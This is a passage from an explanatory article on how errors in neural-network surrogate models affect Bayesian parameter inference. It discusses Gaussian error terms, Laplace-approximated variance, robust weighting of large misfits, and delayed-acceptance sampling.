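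The method assumes that the surrogate's errors follow the same normal distribution for all parameter values. Grandón and Sellentin checked this by dividing the parameter range into patches, and found that in most patches the average error was within two standard deviations of the overall average. This check is loose enough that, in the example above, it would pass a patch where the surrogate was 1.1 too high instead of 0.6, even though the corrected estimate there would still be 0.25 too low.

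Letting the error vary with the parameters doesn't always improve the result. Grandón and Sellentin report that when Mootoovaloo and colleagues used a Gaussian process to do this in 2020, their result was further from the correct one than if they had ignored the error.

### Is a normal error term good enough?

Jimenez-Beltran, Vergari and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Surrogates with Uncertainty Quantification for Inverse Problems*, use a surrogate whose variance depends on the parameters. They train a network to solve differential equations, apply the Laplace approximation to its last layer and add the resulting covariance to that of the measurement noise. The likelihood also includes a factor that falls as the total variance rises. Without this factor, parameters for which the surrogate is very uncertain would seem to fit almost any data.

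This variance doesn't come from measured errors, and its size depends on technical settings. When Jimenez-Beltran and colleagues chose two of these settings together by maximizing the likelihood, the uncertainty shrank very quickly. Fixing one of the two settings at 1 gave more reliable results.

A surrogate's variance can be useful even if it is too large or too small. In *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Atila and Spence (2026) trained networks to predict how structures, including a 37-storey steel frame, move in an earthquake. The predicted variance tended to be higher where the error was larger. Engineers could therefore use it to choose which cases to simulate in full, but the correlation doesn't show that the variance is the right size.

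Reimann, Urbainczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating surrogate model error in inverse problems via generalised Bayesian inference*, object to relying on a normal distribution for the surrogate's error. At any particular parameter values, the error is a fixed number, and its pattern across the outputs is generally unknown. The likelihood may therefore be misspecified and the result overconfident, even when the likelihood includes the surrogate's variance.

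They propose giving less weight to large misfits. If d is the difference between the data and the surrogate's output, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the usual log-likelihood contains −d²/2. One version of their method multiplies this by

1 / (1 + d²/q²),

where q is a setting. The penalty for a poor fit then never exceeds q²/2, however large d becomes. In the example with the biased surrogate, the true value of 5.0 has d = 3. Ordinarily it would be about 1% as likely as the best fit of 4.7, but with q = 2 it is about 25% as likely.

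The best fit stays at 4.7 because the weighted penalty still rises with d. The method can make an inference less overconfident, but it can't remove a bias the way subtracting the average measured error does. It can also make the range too wide. With q = 2 and no other adjustment, even a very poor fit remains at least 14% as likely as a perfect one. Reimann and colleagues also test a version that doubles the penalty to limit this effect. Their work focuses on Gaussian-process surrogates, so the evidence for neural networks is less direct.

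Another option is to use the real simulation for a small number of checks. Jimenez-Beltran and colleagues do this with delayed-acceptance sampling, which screens each proposed set of parameters with the surrogate and then uses the simulation to test those that pass. If many of them fail the second test, the surrogate is distorting the inference. A short run takes much less computation than using the simulation throughout, and it tests the surrogate at parameter values that fit the data well. It could still miss good values that the surrogate wrongly screens out.
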